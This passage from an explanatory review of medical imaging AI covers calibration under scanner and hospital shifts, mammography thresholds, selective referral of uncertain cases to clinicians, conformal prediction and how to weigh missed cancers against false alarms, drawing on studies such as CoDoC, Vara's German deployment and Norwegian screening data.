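All four AUCs fell, but by how much is uncertain. The Stanford figures come from only 202 images, and at the 3.5 per cent prevalence that Zhang and colleagues give for CheXpert, about seven of them would show a pneumothorax. The researchers also used these images to choose the best version of each network, which tends to make the Stanford results better than they would be on new patients.

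DenseNet was better at detecting pneumothorax at Stanford, and ResNet was better in Boston. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the best network at its home hospital may not be the best elsewhere is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it. The confidence intervals overlap widely at both sites, and the order did not reverse for effusion. It also did not reverse among the 147 Boston images that showed no other listed condition, although only 20 of those showed a pneumothorax.

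Zhang and colleagues used heat maps to look for an explanation. In 15 of the 18 pneumothorax cases that DenseNet identified with high confidence, the map concentrated on the upper right lung. All eight of its confident false alarms showed the same pattern. In its confident misses, the map highlighted the image edges and areas outside the body. ResNet, whose maps covered both lungs more evenly, made only four confident false alarms. The researchers suggest that DenseNet had learned where a pneumothorax tends to appear at Stanford, where catheters placed on the right side may cause many of the cases.

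They did not test this explanation. During training, the program flipped images left to right at random, so a right-sided pneumothorax would have appeared on the left about half the time. A network seems unlikely to learn a preference for one side from such images. The maps also cover only a few cases.

### Did temperature scaling make the errors worse?

Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each network and disease on the 202 Stanford images, then applied these temperatures in Boston. They measured danger by the average confidence of the wrong answers.

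| | Temperature | ECE in Boston, before and after | Confidence when wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, ResNet | 0.805 | 0.022, 0.028 | 0.833, 0.864 |
| Pneumothorax, DenseNet | 0.820 | 0.049, 0.046 | 0.791, 0.819 |
| Effusion, ResNet | 0.746 | 0.181, 0.181 | 0.721, 0.764 |
| Effusion, DenseNet | 0.764 | 0.100, 0.105 | 0.702, 0.741 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings only because all four temperatures were below 1, which makes every score more extreme, whether the answer is right or wrong. At a temperature of 0.746, a wrong answer's confidence rises from 0.72 to 0.78. The same would have happened at Stanford, so the rise does not support the researchers' conclusion that calibration fitted at one hospital does not transfer safely to another.

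The researchers could have fitted new temperatures on Boston images to check whether the Stanford ones suited the Boston patients. If the new temperatures had come out above 1, the Stanford temperatures would have moved the scores in the wrong direction. The Brier score was slightly worse after scaling in three settings and unchanged in the fourth, but the intervals overlap. The pneumothorax temperatures could easily have been wrong for Stanford too, because they were fitted on about seven positive cases.

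The ResNet's calibration error for effusion was 0.100 at Stanford and 0.181 in Boston, and temperature scaling left the Boston error at 0.181. The scores may have needed a constant added to them, which Zhang and colleagues did not try. The definition of effusion had also changed, because they counted "uncertain" labels as positive in training but excluded them in Boston.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from 420 models, both CNNs and transformers, trained on eight tasks that included the move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. For single networks, the most reliable method was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration images. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. The textures probably raise the temperature and so make the scores less extreme, which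 suits a hospital where the network makes more mistakes. On several tasks, including the chest X-rays, this method worsened calibration at the original site.

Networks adapted from large pre-trained models were better calibrated after a shift than those trained from scratch. Averaging three networks also helped, especially when the researchers calibrated each one first, but using textures in that calibration often did harm. None of these methods replaces the prevalence correction, because temperature scaling, even with textures, doesn't adjust for a change in how common a disease is.

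### Thresholds on new mammography machines

A programme that uses only a threshold has a related problem, because a shift in scores changes how many women score above it. The mammography systems in the following studies are commercial products and may not be purely convolutional.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system at two London screening services without affecting any woman's care. They had set the system's thresholds on mammograms from around 2016 and applied those thresholds from late 2023. The system would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, whereas the first human reader recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. Yet its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images.

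After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7 per cent at one service and 10 per cent at the other. The first readers recalled 4.7 per cent at both, so only one service met the target of keeping the system within two percentage points of the first reader. New equipment probably contributed to the system's higher recall rates. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3 per cent of those imaged on its predecessor.

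Changing the threshold cannot help if the network ranks patients poorly on the new machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) used one commercial product to score 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three machines on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score of cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
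| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Cancers flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 67 of 74 | 19 of 21 | 23 of 35 |
| Cancers flagged at the machine's own threshold | 65 of 74 | 19 of 21 | 27 of 35 |

With a separate threshold for the Philips machine, the software detected four of the cancers it had missed but still missed eight, while the radiologists had missed two. These figures probably overstate how well the separate thresholds work, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same images. Blum and colleagues advise against using the software on a machine where adjustment does not restore its performance.

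### A bound on calibration error

None of these corrections guarantees how far the scores can be off. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to provide a guarantee in *CalCErt*, but only for very small changes to the image, such as those an attacker might make. They sort cases into bins by confidence and, for each bin, calculate

calibration error after the change ≤ measured error + allowance for chance + L × R

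R is the size of the largest change allowed, and L is the steepest rate at which confidence changes with the image among the cases in the bin. The allowance for chance is √(ln(2/0.05) / 2m) for m cases, which is 0.096 for 200 cases. With the paper's R of 0.1, a measured error of 0.03 and an L of 0.5 give a bound of 0.03 + 0.096 + (0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.18.

The researchers tested the method on 11 collections of small medical images, mostly with vision transformers but also with a CNN, ResNet-18. On data like those used for calibration, 95 to 99 per cent of the CNN's bins stayed within the bound, depending on the type of change. But the bounds were loose, differing from the actual error by 0.44 to 0.59 on average. A bound that allows a score of 0.9 to be wrong by up to 50 percentage points is of little use to a doctor. The method also approximates L from the slope at the original image, so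 the bound can fail even when its other assumptions hold.

An R of 0.1 represents a far smaller change to an image than switching scanners would cause. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 greyscale image, each pixel changes by about 0.0004, roughly a ninth of one step on a 256-step brightness scale. On three collections where the test images differed from the calibration images, only 23 to 57 per cent of the CNN's bins stayed within the bound. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step.

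### How many labelled cases a hospital needs

A hospital that cannot assume the disease looks the same has to compare scores with its own patients' diagnoses. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, but the number of patients with the disease limits how precisely it can fit them. Guidance on sample size comes from research on clinical risk models, which face the same problem. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a similar rule of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each, but finds that simulating the particular situation gives a more reliable sample size.

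Calibration curves from smaller samples can mislead. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. The curves varied widely by chance alone. The Stanford set has far fewer positive cases, with only about seven cases of pneumothorax in 202. Even the prevalence is therefore uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 7 per cent.

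Collecting 100 cases of a rare disease requires many patients. A breast screening service would need to screen about 11,000 women to find 100 cancers at the English rate of about 9 per 1,000. Counting interval cancers as well would take another three years.

A hospital can reduce the labelling by fitting the correction to all its known cancers and a random sample of its healthy patients, then using the odds formula to restore the true prevalence. The two groups must come from the same machines. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for three AI systems using cancers imaged on GE machines and healthy women imaged on Philips machines. Applying these thresholds to a representative population raised false positives by 59 to 137 per cent. Setting the threshold entirely on GE images and using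 it on Philips images raised false positives by 63 to 442 per cent. The reverse mismatch reduced the number of cancers detected by 13 to 33 per cent.

Luo and colleagues propose that small hospitals pool their results by each sharing just two figures, the network's accuracy and its average confidence. The developer would then adjust the temperature until average confidence matches accuracy. This protects patients' privacy and needs less data, but it cannot correct for prevalence, and a single temperature for all the hospitals ignores the differences between them.

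Hospitals need to repeat the check when the scanner, its software or the network changes. Kelly and colleagues monitored the recall rate because, unlike cancer outcomes, it was available within days. A rising recall rate can be a sign that the scores have shifted, but a hospital can't tell from the rate whether the extra recalls are false alarms or cancers.

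## Can the network tell which cases a clinician should read?

A network's confidence often helps identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. A hospital can then let the software handle high-confidence cases and refer the rest to a clinician, an approach called selective prediction. This approach doesn't protect patients from high-confidence mistakes, which are a particular risk when images differ from those the network was trained on.

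### Keeping the confident cases

The program gives every case a confidence score, usually its highest softmax score. It keeps the cases above a cutoff and refers the rest to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

Suppose a network reads 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. The hospital refers the 200 cases with the lowest confidence. The benefit depends on how many of the 50 errors are among them:

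| Errors among the 200 referred | Errors among the 800 kept | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1.25% |
| 10 (as in a random choice) | 40 | 5% |
| 2 (nearly all errors are confident) | 48 | 6% |

In the last row, clinicians spend their time on 198 cases that the network got right, and the network's answers on the cases they don't see are less reliable than before.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the kept cases against the coverage for every cutoff. In the first row, the error rate is 5 per cent at full coverage and 1.25 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is roughly the average error rate over all cutoffs, so lower is better. It falls if the network makes fewer mistakes or if its mistakes have lower confidence. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also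 reports a variant based on generalized risk, which is the number of errors among the kept cases divided by the total number of cases. In the first row, this is 10 out of 1,000, or 1 per cent, at 80 per cent coverage.

The curve counts every referred case as correctly diagnosed, but clinicians make mistakes too, and the referred cases may be hard for them. If they get 30 of the 200 wrong, the total is 40 errors in 1,000 cases, not much better than the original 50.

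A network with a low error rate can also miss many cancers. Suppose 80 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, and the network classifies 8,000 of the mammograms without referring them to a clinician, with eight errors. Its error rate is 0.1 per cent, but if all eight errors are false negatives, it has missed a tenth of the cancers.

Selective prediction depends on the order of the confidence values, not on their calibration. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score preserves that order, so it does not change the risk-coverage curve. Calibration therefore does not show whether a network is good at choosing which cases to refer to a clinician.

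### Where the confidence comes from

The highest softmax score can be used as a measure of confidence without extra computation, with low-scoring cases referred to a clinician. For a yes-or-no finding, it is lowest when the score for disease is near 0.5, so this makes sense if 0.5 is also the threshold for a positive result. A screening programme might instead recall women who score above 0.03. A score of 0.031 is then a borderline positive, but the case would not be referred because the highest score is 0.969, for "healthy". Such a programme should refer cases close to its own threshold.

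Dropout provides another signal. During training, it sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying on a few of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. If they leave it on and run the same image through the network 20 times, they get 20 slightly different scores. The networks in an ensemble also give a range of scores.

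The spread of the scores can distinguish between images with the same average score. If every pass gives a score near 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. If half the passes give 0.95 and half give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the scores differ sharply between versions of the network, which may be because the training data contained few similar images.

Detectors of unfamiliar images are meant to catch cases that the network should not score at all, such as a knee X-ray sent to a network trained on chest X-rays. One kind compares the values an image produces just before the network's last layer with those produced by the training images, and flags the image if it is too far from all of them. This can catch the knee X-ray, but probably not a faint cancer that looks like normal tissue.

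### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set includes the correct one. For a target of 90 per cent, it works as follows:

1. The hospital collects n labelled cases that the network did not train on. For each case, the program calculates 1 minus the score of the correct diagnosis.
2. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th value. Call it q.
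3. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis that scores at least 0.3. A patient with scores of 0.95 for "disease" and 0.05 for "healthy" gets the set {disease}. A patient with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both, and the hospital can refer that case. The guarantee is

P(the set includes the correct diagnosis) ≥ 0.9

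The coverage guarantee holds even for a poor network, although its prediction sets tend to be larger. It requires the labelled cases and the new patient to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as if they had been drawn at random from one pool. A new scanner or a change in prevalence breaks this condition.

The guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among the cases the software keeps. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a set with both diagnoses, which is always right, and the other 500 get a single diagnosis. If 100 of the single diagnoses are wrong, 90 per cent of all sets are still right, but the error rate among the kept cases is 20 per cent. If a disease affects 1 per cent of people, the guarantee holds even if the software gives everyone the set {healthy}. Developers can reduce this problem by calculating q separately for ill and healthy patients, if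 they have data from enough ill patients.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared methods for estimating uncertainty in the diagnosis of retinal diseases. Prediction sets based on the raw scores included the correct diagnosis much less often than intended, and conformal prediction brought that rate closer to the target. Referring uncertain cases to clinicians substantially reduced errors for glaucoma with several networks, but the share of cases that could be left to the software depended on the network and the uncertainty method.

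### Better ranking, more missed abnormalities

An ensemble can improve referral but miss more disease. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam trained two small vision transformers, not CNNs, to classify 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal. They compared the better network with an ensemble that averaged both networks' scores.

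| | Best single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Abnormal cells missed (of 675) | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells called abnormal (of 242) | 21 | 11 |

The ensemble made no errors among its about 668 most confident images, compared with about 168 for the single network. This difference depends on one image for each system, its most confident mistake, so another sample could change it greatly. The AURC is stronger evidence, because the ensemble had the lower value in all five rounds of testing.

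In addition, the researchers could calculate the error-free share only after seeing the correct answers, but a clinic has to choose its cutoff in advance. Even if a clinic had chosen this cutoff, finding no errors in 668 images would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.45 per cent.

Albzour and Lam explain that averaging the two networks' scores made them less extreme, which softened either network's confident mistakes but also made the confidence values less accurate. They had fitted a temperature to each network before averaging. Fitting another to the averaged scores might have lowered the ECE without changing the order of those scores.

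The four extra missed abnormalities are harder to dismiss, although the numbers are small. The AURC weights missed abnormalities and false alarms equally, so a system that a screening programme would reject can still have the better AURC. Nearly three-quarters of these cells were abnormal, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal, so the results do not show how either system would perform in screening.

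### Silent failures on new images

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence a silent failure. They trained CNNs on chest X-rays, skin images, CT scans of lung nodules and microscope images of cells, then compared nine confidence signals on familiar and shifted images. The table gives the AURC, in per cent, for three of them. ConfidNet is an addition to the network that learns to estimate whether the network's diagnosis is right.

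| Test images | Highest softmax score | Average softmax with dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, familiar sources | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Chest X-rays, new source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Skin, familiar | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Skin, new clinic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Skin, new types of lesion | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| Lung nodules, familiar | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Lung nodules, new appearance | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 |

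For skin lesions of a type missing from the training data, about half of the kept diagnoses were wrong, averaged over all cutoffs. None of the nine signals brought this figure below 45 per cent. The increases in AURC elsewhere are harder to interpret, because a new hospital can make the network less accurate, its confidence less informative, or both.

Dropout was the best method overall, but it improved on the plain softmax score by at most about one percentage point. The more elaborate signals were inconsistent. One was the best of all the methods on skin images from one new clinic but did poorly on images from another. Dropout helped with artificially brightened chest X-rays but made results worse with darkened ones.

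Bungert and colleagues examined individual failures to find their causes. Some of the malignant lesions from a new clinic were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and so resembled harmless ones. The network can therefore classify such a lesion as harmless with high confidence. The researchers concluded that none of the signals could reliably prevent silent failures.

### Comparing the software with the radiologist

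The cutoffs so far depend only on the network's errors. A better rule would refer a case when the clinician is more likely than the network to be right.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a two-threshold rule for a CNN-based system from the German company Vara, which funded the study. Mammograms scoring below the lower threshold count as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious, while a radiologist reads those in between. The researchers set the thresholds on earlier data, then tested the rule on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms from two other screening sites.

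| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, more cautious | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the cases where it was confident, so the two together could outperform either alone. However, the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident result from the software. It also included only cancers that double reading had found, so it cannot show how the software would handle cancers that both radiologists missed.

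### Learning when to refer

Google's CoDoC learns from past cases which new ones to refer to a clinician. For each past case, it needs the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the image. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) describes the method.

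In a simplified example, ten of 100 past cases that scored about 0.3 had cancer. The software calls them all healthy, so it is right 90 times. The radiologists found seven of the cancers and raised five false alarms, so they were right 92 times, and the rule refers such cases to radiologists. Of 1,000 cases that scored about 0.01, one had cancer. The software again calls them all healthy and is right 999 times. The radiologists found the cancer but raised 40 false alarms, so they were right 960 times, and the rule leaves such cases to the software. If the hospital cares more about missed cancers than false alarms, it can give sensitivity more weight, and the rule will refer more cases.

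Few past cases share any given score, so CoDoC smooths the results across neighbouring scores. This did better than Leibig's method of searching for thresholds when there was little data, and gave nearly the same results when there was plenty.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Unlike the count in the German simulation, this one includes cancers that the radiologists had missed. Double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6 per cent and a specificity of 96.1 per cent. With CoDoC selecting the cases for double reading, sensitivity was 68.3 per cent and specificity was 96.9 per cent. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

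The researchers also applied CoDoC to five commercial products that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data from Bangladesh. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5 percentage points for three products and gave no benefit for the two most accurate. To check whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers trained a more flexible version on the test cases themselves. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on the software alone. Referral by score can help only if clinicians do better than the software in some range of scores, and they hardly ever did for these two products.

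A referral rule may also need local data. The breast software became less accurate on mammograms from a new US population. After the researchers refitted the rule on cases from that population, CoDoC still outperformed both the software and a single radiologist. All of this work used historical records, and *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) says that none of it took place in real clinical settings.

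### A separate measure of uncertainty

Dutch researchers found that adding a measure of uncertainty to the cancer score can improve referral. Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past screening mammograms from Utrecht, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the software's assessments were classed as certain for 38 per cent of the mammograms. If the software alone had decided those cases and radiologists had double-read the rest, the programme would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations instead of 6.7, with almost the same recall rate.

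*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that the new rule left radiologists with 61.9 per cent of the examinations. A simpler rule, which sent only the mammograms with the highest cancer scores for double reading, would have left them with 91.1 per cent. The software's AUC was 0.96 on the cases classed as certain and 0.87 on those classed as uncertain.

Verboom told the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the software was uncertain about. Referring uncertain cases therefore gives radiologists a harder set of images than they usually read. These cases also included more younger women with dense breasts, so the software would refer some groups more often than others.

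### A prospective test in Germany

Vara later built its two-threshold rule into a product certified for use in Europe. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied its use at 12 German screening sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). The software tagged confident negatives as "normal". If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again. The remaining mammograms got neither. Radiologists still read every image, whereas in a 2026 Spanish study about two-thirds of mammograms went unread, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

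Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was similar. The study was not randomised, and some radiologists chose whether to use the software after seeing its "normal" tag. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment is less reliable than random assignment.

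In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms that the software tagged "normal". In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that the software rated normal, nearly twice the rate. The difference could be due to chance, to the way radiologists chose which images to read with the software, or to the tag making them less attentive. They spent less time on tagged images (a median of 16 seconds) than on those with neither a tag nor an alert (30 seconds). Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers, so the true number of cancers among the tagged images is probably higher.

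### What approved products show

Most approved products do not seem to offer this kind of referral. In the perspective article *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, Navarro-Ballester (2026) writes that approved systems do not yet widely use methods for estimating uncertainty and often show only a simple confidence score, but gives no count.

This may be partly because many products are designed for triage. *The clinician-AI interface* covers 104 image-reading products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration up to October 2023, and 59 per cent of them were for triage. If a triage product shows only a flag, a radiologist cannot tell whether an unflagged image scored just below the threshold or far below it.

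A hospital whose product shows a numerical score could fit its own referral rule. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred past cases. For breast screening, the hospital would have to add cancer cases to that sample, because 300 ordinary mammograms would include only about three.

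## How should a missed disease be weighed against a false alarm?

Weighing a missed disease against a false alarm requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Once a hospital or screening programme has chosen that number, it can calculate the threshold for a calibrated network with simple arithmetic, but agreeing on the number is much harder. Radiologists' recall decisions imply that missing a breast cancer is as bad as 100 to 160 false alarms, while surveys of patients and the public have produced figures from about ten to several thousand.

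### The harm on each side

A false negative delays treatment until the cancer causes symptoms or the next screen finds it, possibly at a later stage. It can also falsely reassure people, which may lead them to dismiss symptoms (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*). Delaying treatment by two years may matter little for a slow-growing tumour but a great deal for an aggressive one.

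False alarms do less harm each, but they are far more common. About one in five European women who attend screening every two years from age 50 to 69 will have one, and 3 per cent will have a biopsy because of one, according to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*. Only 64 per cent of women with a false alarm had received the all-clear after six months. Women tend to attend screening to confirm that they are healthy, so a recall comes as a shock, as Long, Brooks and colleagues (2019) found in *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?*

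A false alarm can also lead to a missed disease later. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites US data in which 77 per cent of women returned for screening after a correct negative result, but only 61 per cent after a false alarm that required early follow-up. In another study, women who stayed away after a false alarm had about three times the odds of an interval cancer. False-positive mammograms also have a direct cost of about $2.8 billion a year in the United States.

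Even a correct positive result can be harmful, because the cancer it detects might never have caused symptoms or death. This is called overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed patient goes through treatment for no benefit, and will probably believe that screening saved her life. Published estimates of how often overdiagnosis happens range from about 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent, depending on the method. Doctors cannot tell which individual cancers are overdiagnosed, so every count of a network's successes includes them.

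### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a patient has a chance p of disease. Let C_FN be the harm of a miss and C_FP the harm of a false alarm, each measured against the right decision for the same patient. The expected harms are

calling the case positive: (1 − p) × C_FP

calling the case negative: p × C_FN

A positive call does less harm when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

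p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the threshold for recalling a patient is a 1/50, or 2 per cent, chance of disease. Among 50 people who each have that chance, one is ill on average. Recalling all of them causes 49 false alarms and recalling none causes one miss, so the two choices are equally bad.

The predicted probability at which a patient should be flagged depends only on the ratio of the harm of a missed disease to the harm of a false alarm. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10 per cent, and a ratio of 99 gives 1 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent, the default in much software, gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary recall.

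BI-RADS, a standard system that radiologists use to classify breast findings, recommends early follow-up imaging for lesions with at most a 2 per cent chance of cancer. Lesions above that threshold usually lead to a biopsy. The threshold implies that missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. But a "miss" here only delays diagnosis by some months while doctors monitor the lesion, so the ratio should be higher for a cancer that nobody is monitoring.

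Doctors can disagree widely about how many false alarms to accept per case of disease found, even for a single decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumour. The usual threshold for advanced surgery is a 10 per cent chance of cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5 per cent, which means accepting 19 unnecessary advanced operations per cancer, to 40 per cent, which means accepting 1.5.

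The formula works only with probabilities that are calibrated for the patients being tested. With uncalibrated scores, a hospital can find the equivalent threshold by counting cases. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops when the next step would add more than 49 false alarms for each extra cancer found.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts cancers found and false alarms on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's profit, with true positives as income, false positives as expenditure and the exchange rate converting one into the other. For N patients and a threshold probability t,

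net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / N

At t = 2 per cent, t / (1 − t) is 1/49, so 49 false alarms cancel out one cancer found.

The system from the first section found 90 of 100 cancers among 10,000 people and raised 495 false alarms. Suppose a higher threshold would find 80 cancers and raise 198 false alarms. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 people.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Recall everyone | Recall nobody |
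|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 90 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| False alarms | 495 | 198 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 49 false alarms | 80 | 76 | −102 | 0 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 9 false alarms | 35 | 58 | −1,000 | 0 |

The lower threshold finds ten more cancers but produces 297 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra cancer. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 30 false alarms. If two of the ten extra cancers were overdiagnosed, there would be about 37 false alarms per useful diagnosis, and two patients would be treated unnecessarily.

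A decision curve plots the net benefit of using a model, treating everyone and treating nobody across a range of threshold probabilities. Readers who weigh missed disease and false alarms differently can therefore compare these options at their own thresholds. Vickers and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 10 per cent of men with a raised level of the blood marker PSA have high-grade prostate cancer. At a threshold of 10 per cent, using a prediction model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 needless biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancer. At thresholds below 2 or 3 per cent, biopsying every man is slightly better, because a patient who is that worried about cancer should not rely on an imperfect test.

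Net benefit also reveals calibration errors that the AUC does not. If the model divided every risk by ten, a man with a 40 per cent risk would hear that his risk was 4 per cent and might decline a biopsy.

### Why a fixed sensitivity target can mislead

Developers can avoid deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed disease by fixing the sensitivity instead, for example by requiring the network to find at least 90 per cent of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues argue that such a target has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold needed to reach it depends on the specificity and the prevalence.

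Suppose that raising a network's sensitivity from 85 to 90 per cent lowers its specificity by ten percentage points. In a screening programme with a prevalence of 1 per cent, the network would find five more cancers per 10,000 people and raise 990 more false alarms, or 198 for each extra cancer found. In a clinic with a prevalence of 10 per cent, it would find 50 more cancers and raise 900 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer. If missing one cancer is considered as bad as 49 false alarms, the higher sensitivity makes sense in the clinic but not in the screening programme. The number of false alarms can also rise sharply when the images change. The pneumonia network set to catch 95 per cent of cases wrongly flagged 77 per cent of healthy patients in Indiana.

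Another common method is to choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This gives the two measures equal weight, but it does not give a miss and a false alarm equal weight. When 1 per cent of people have a disease, one percentage point of sensitivity is one case per 10,000 people and one point of specificity is 99 false alarms, so the method treats one miss as equal to 99 false alarms. At a prevalence of 10 per cent, it would treat a miss as equal to nine. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that a threshold chosen this way may therefore imply a different ratio in a new population, and advises researchers to state the ratio they use.

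### A million Norwegian mammograms

Removing low-scoring mammograms from the radiologists' queue saves reading time and reduces false alarms. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) measured how many cancers this might miss. They ran Vara's software on 1,017,208 examinations from ten Norwegian centres between 2004 and 2021, each already read by two radiologists, and counted the cancers among the examinations with the lowest scores. The last column below is calculated from the others.

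| Share called negative | Examinations | Screen-detected cancers (of 5,977) | Interval cancers (of 1,812) | Extra examinations spared per extra screen-detected cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 509,000 | 21 | 342 | – |
| 70% | 712,000 | 107 | 625 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 814,000 | 200 | 838 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 915,000 | 423 | 1,116 | 460 |

Going from 70 to 90 per cent would spare radiologists another 203,000 examinations but miss another 316 screen-detected cancers, or one for every 640 examinations spared. At 90 per cent, the overall average would be only one missed cancer per 2,200 examinations spared, but the step from 80 to 90 per cent would miss one per 460.

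With double reading, 640 examinations require about 1,300 readings. Radiologists in the German study by Eisemann and colleagues took a median of 16 to 30 seconds to read mammograms without an alert, so the programme would save very roughly six to eleven hours of reading for each cancer missed. It would also avoid some false alarms, since radiologists would have recalled some of the healthy women in this group.

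The 107 cancers at the 70 per cent setting were somewhat less dangerous than those the software scored highest. The invasive ones had a median diameter of 10 mm, compared with 13 mm, and 17 per cent were of the highest grade, compared with 20 per cent. But 18 per cent had reached the lymph nodes. Both radiologists had rated 12 of the 107 as at least moderately suspicious, and Hovda and colleagues think the software should probably have scored these higher.

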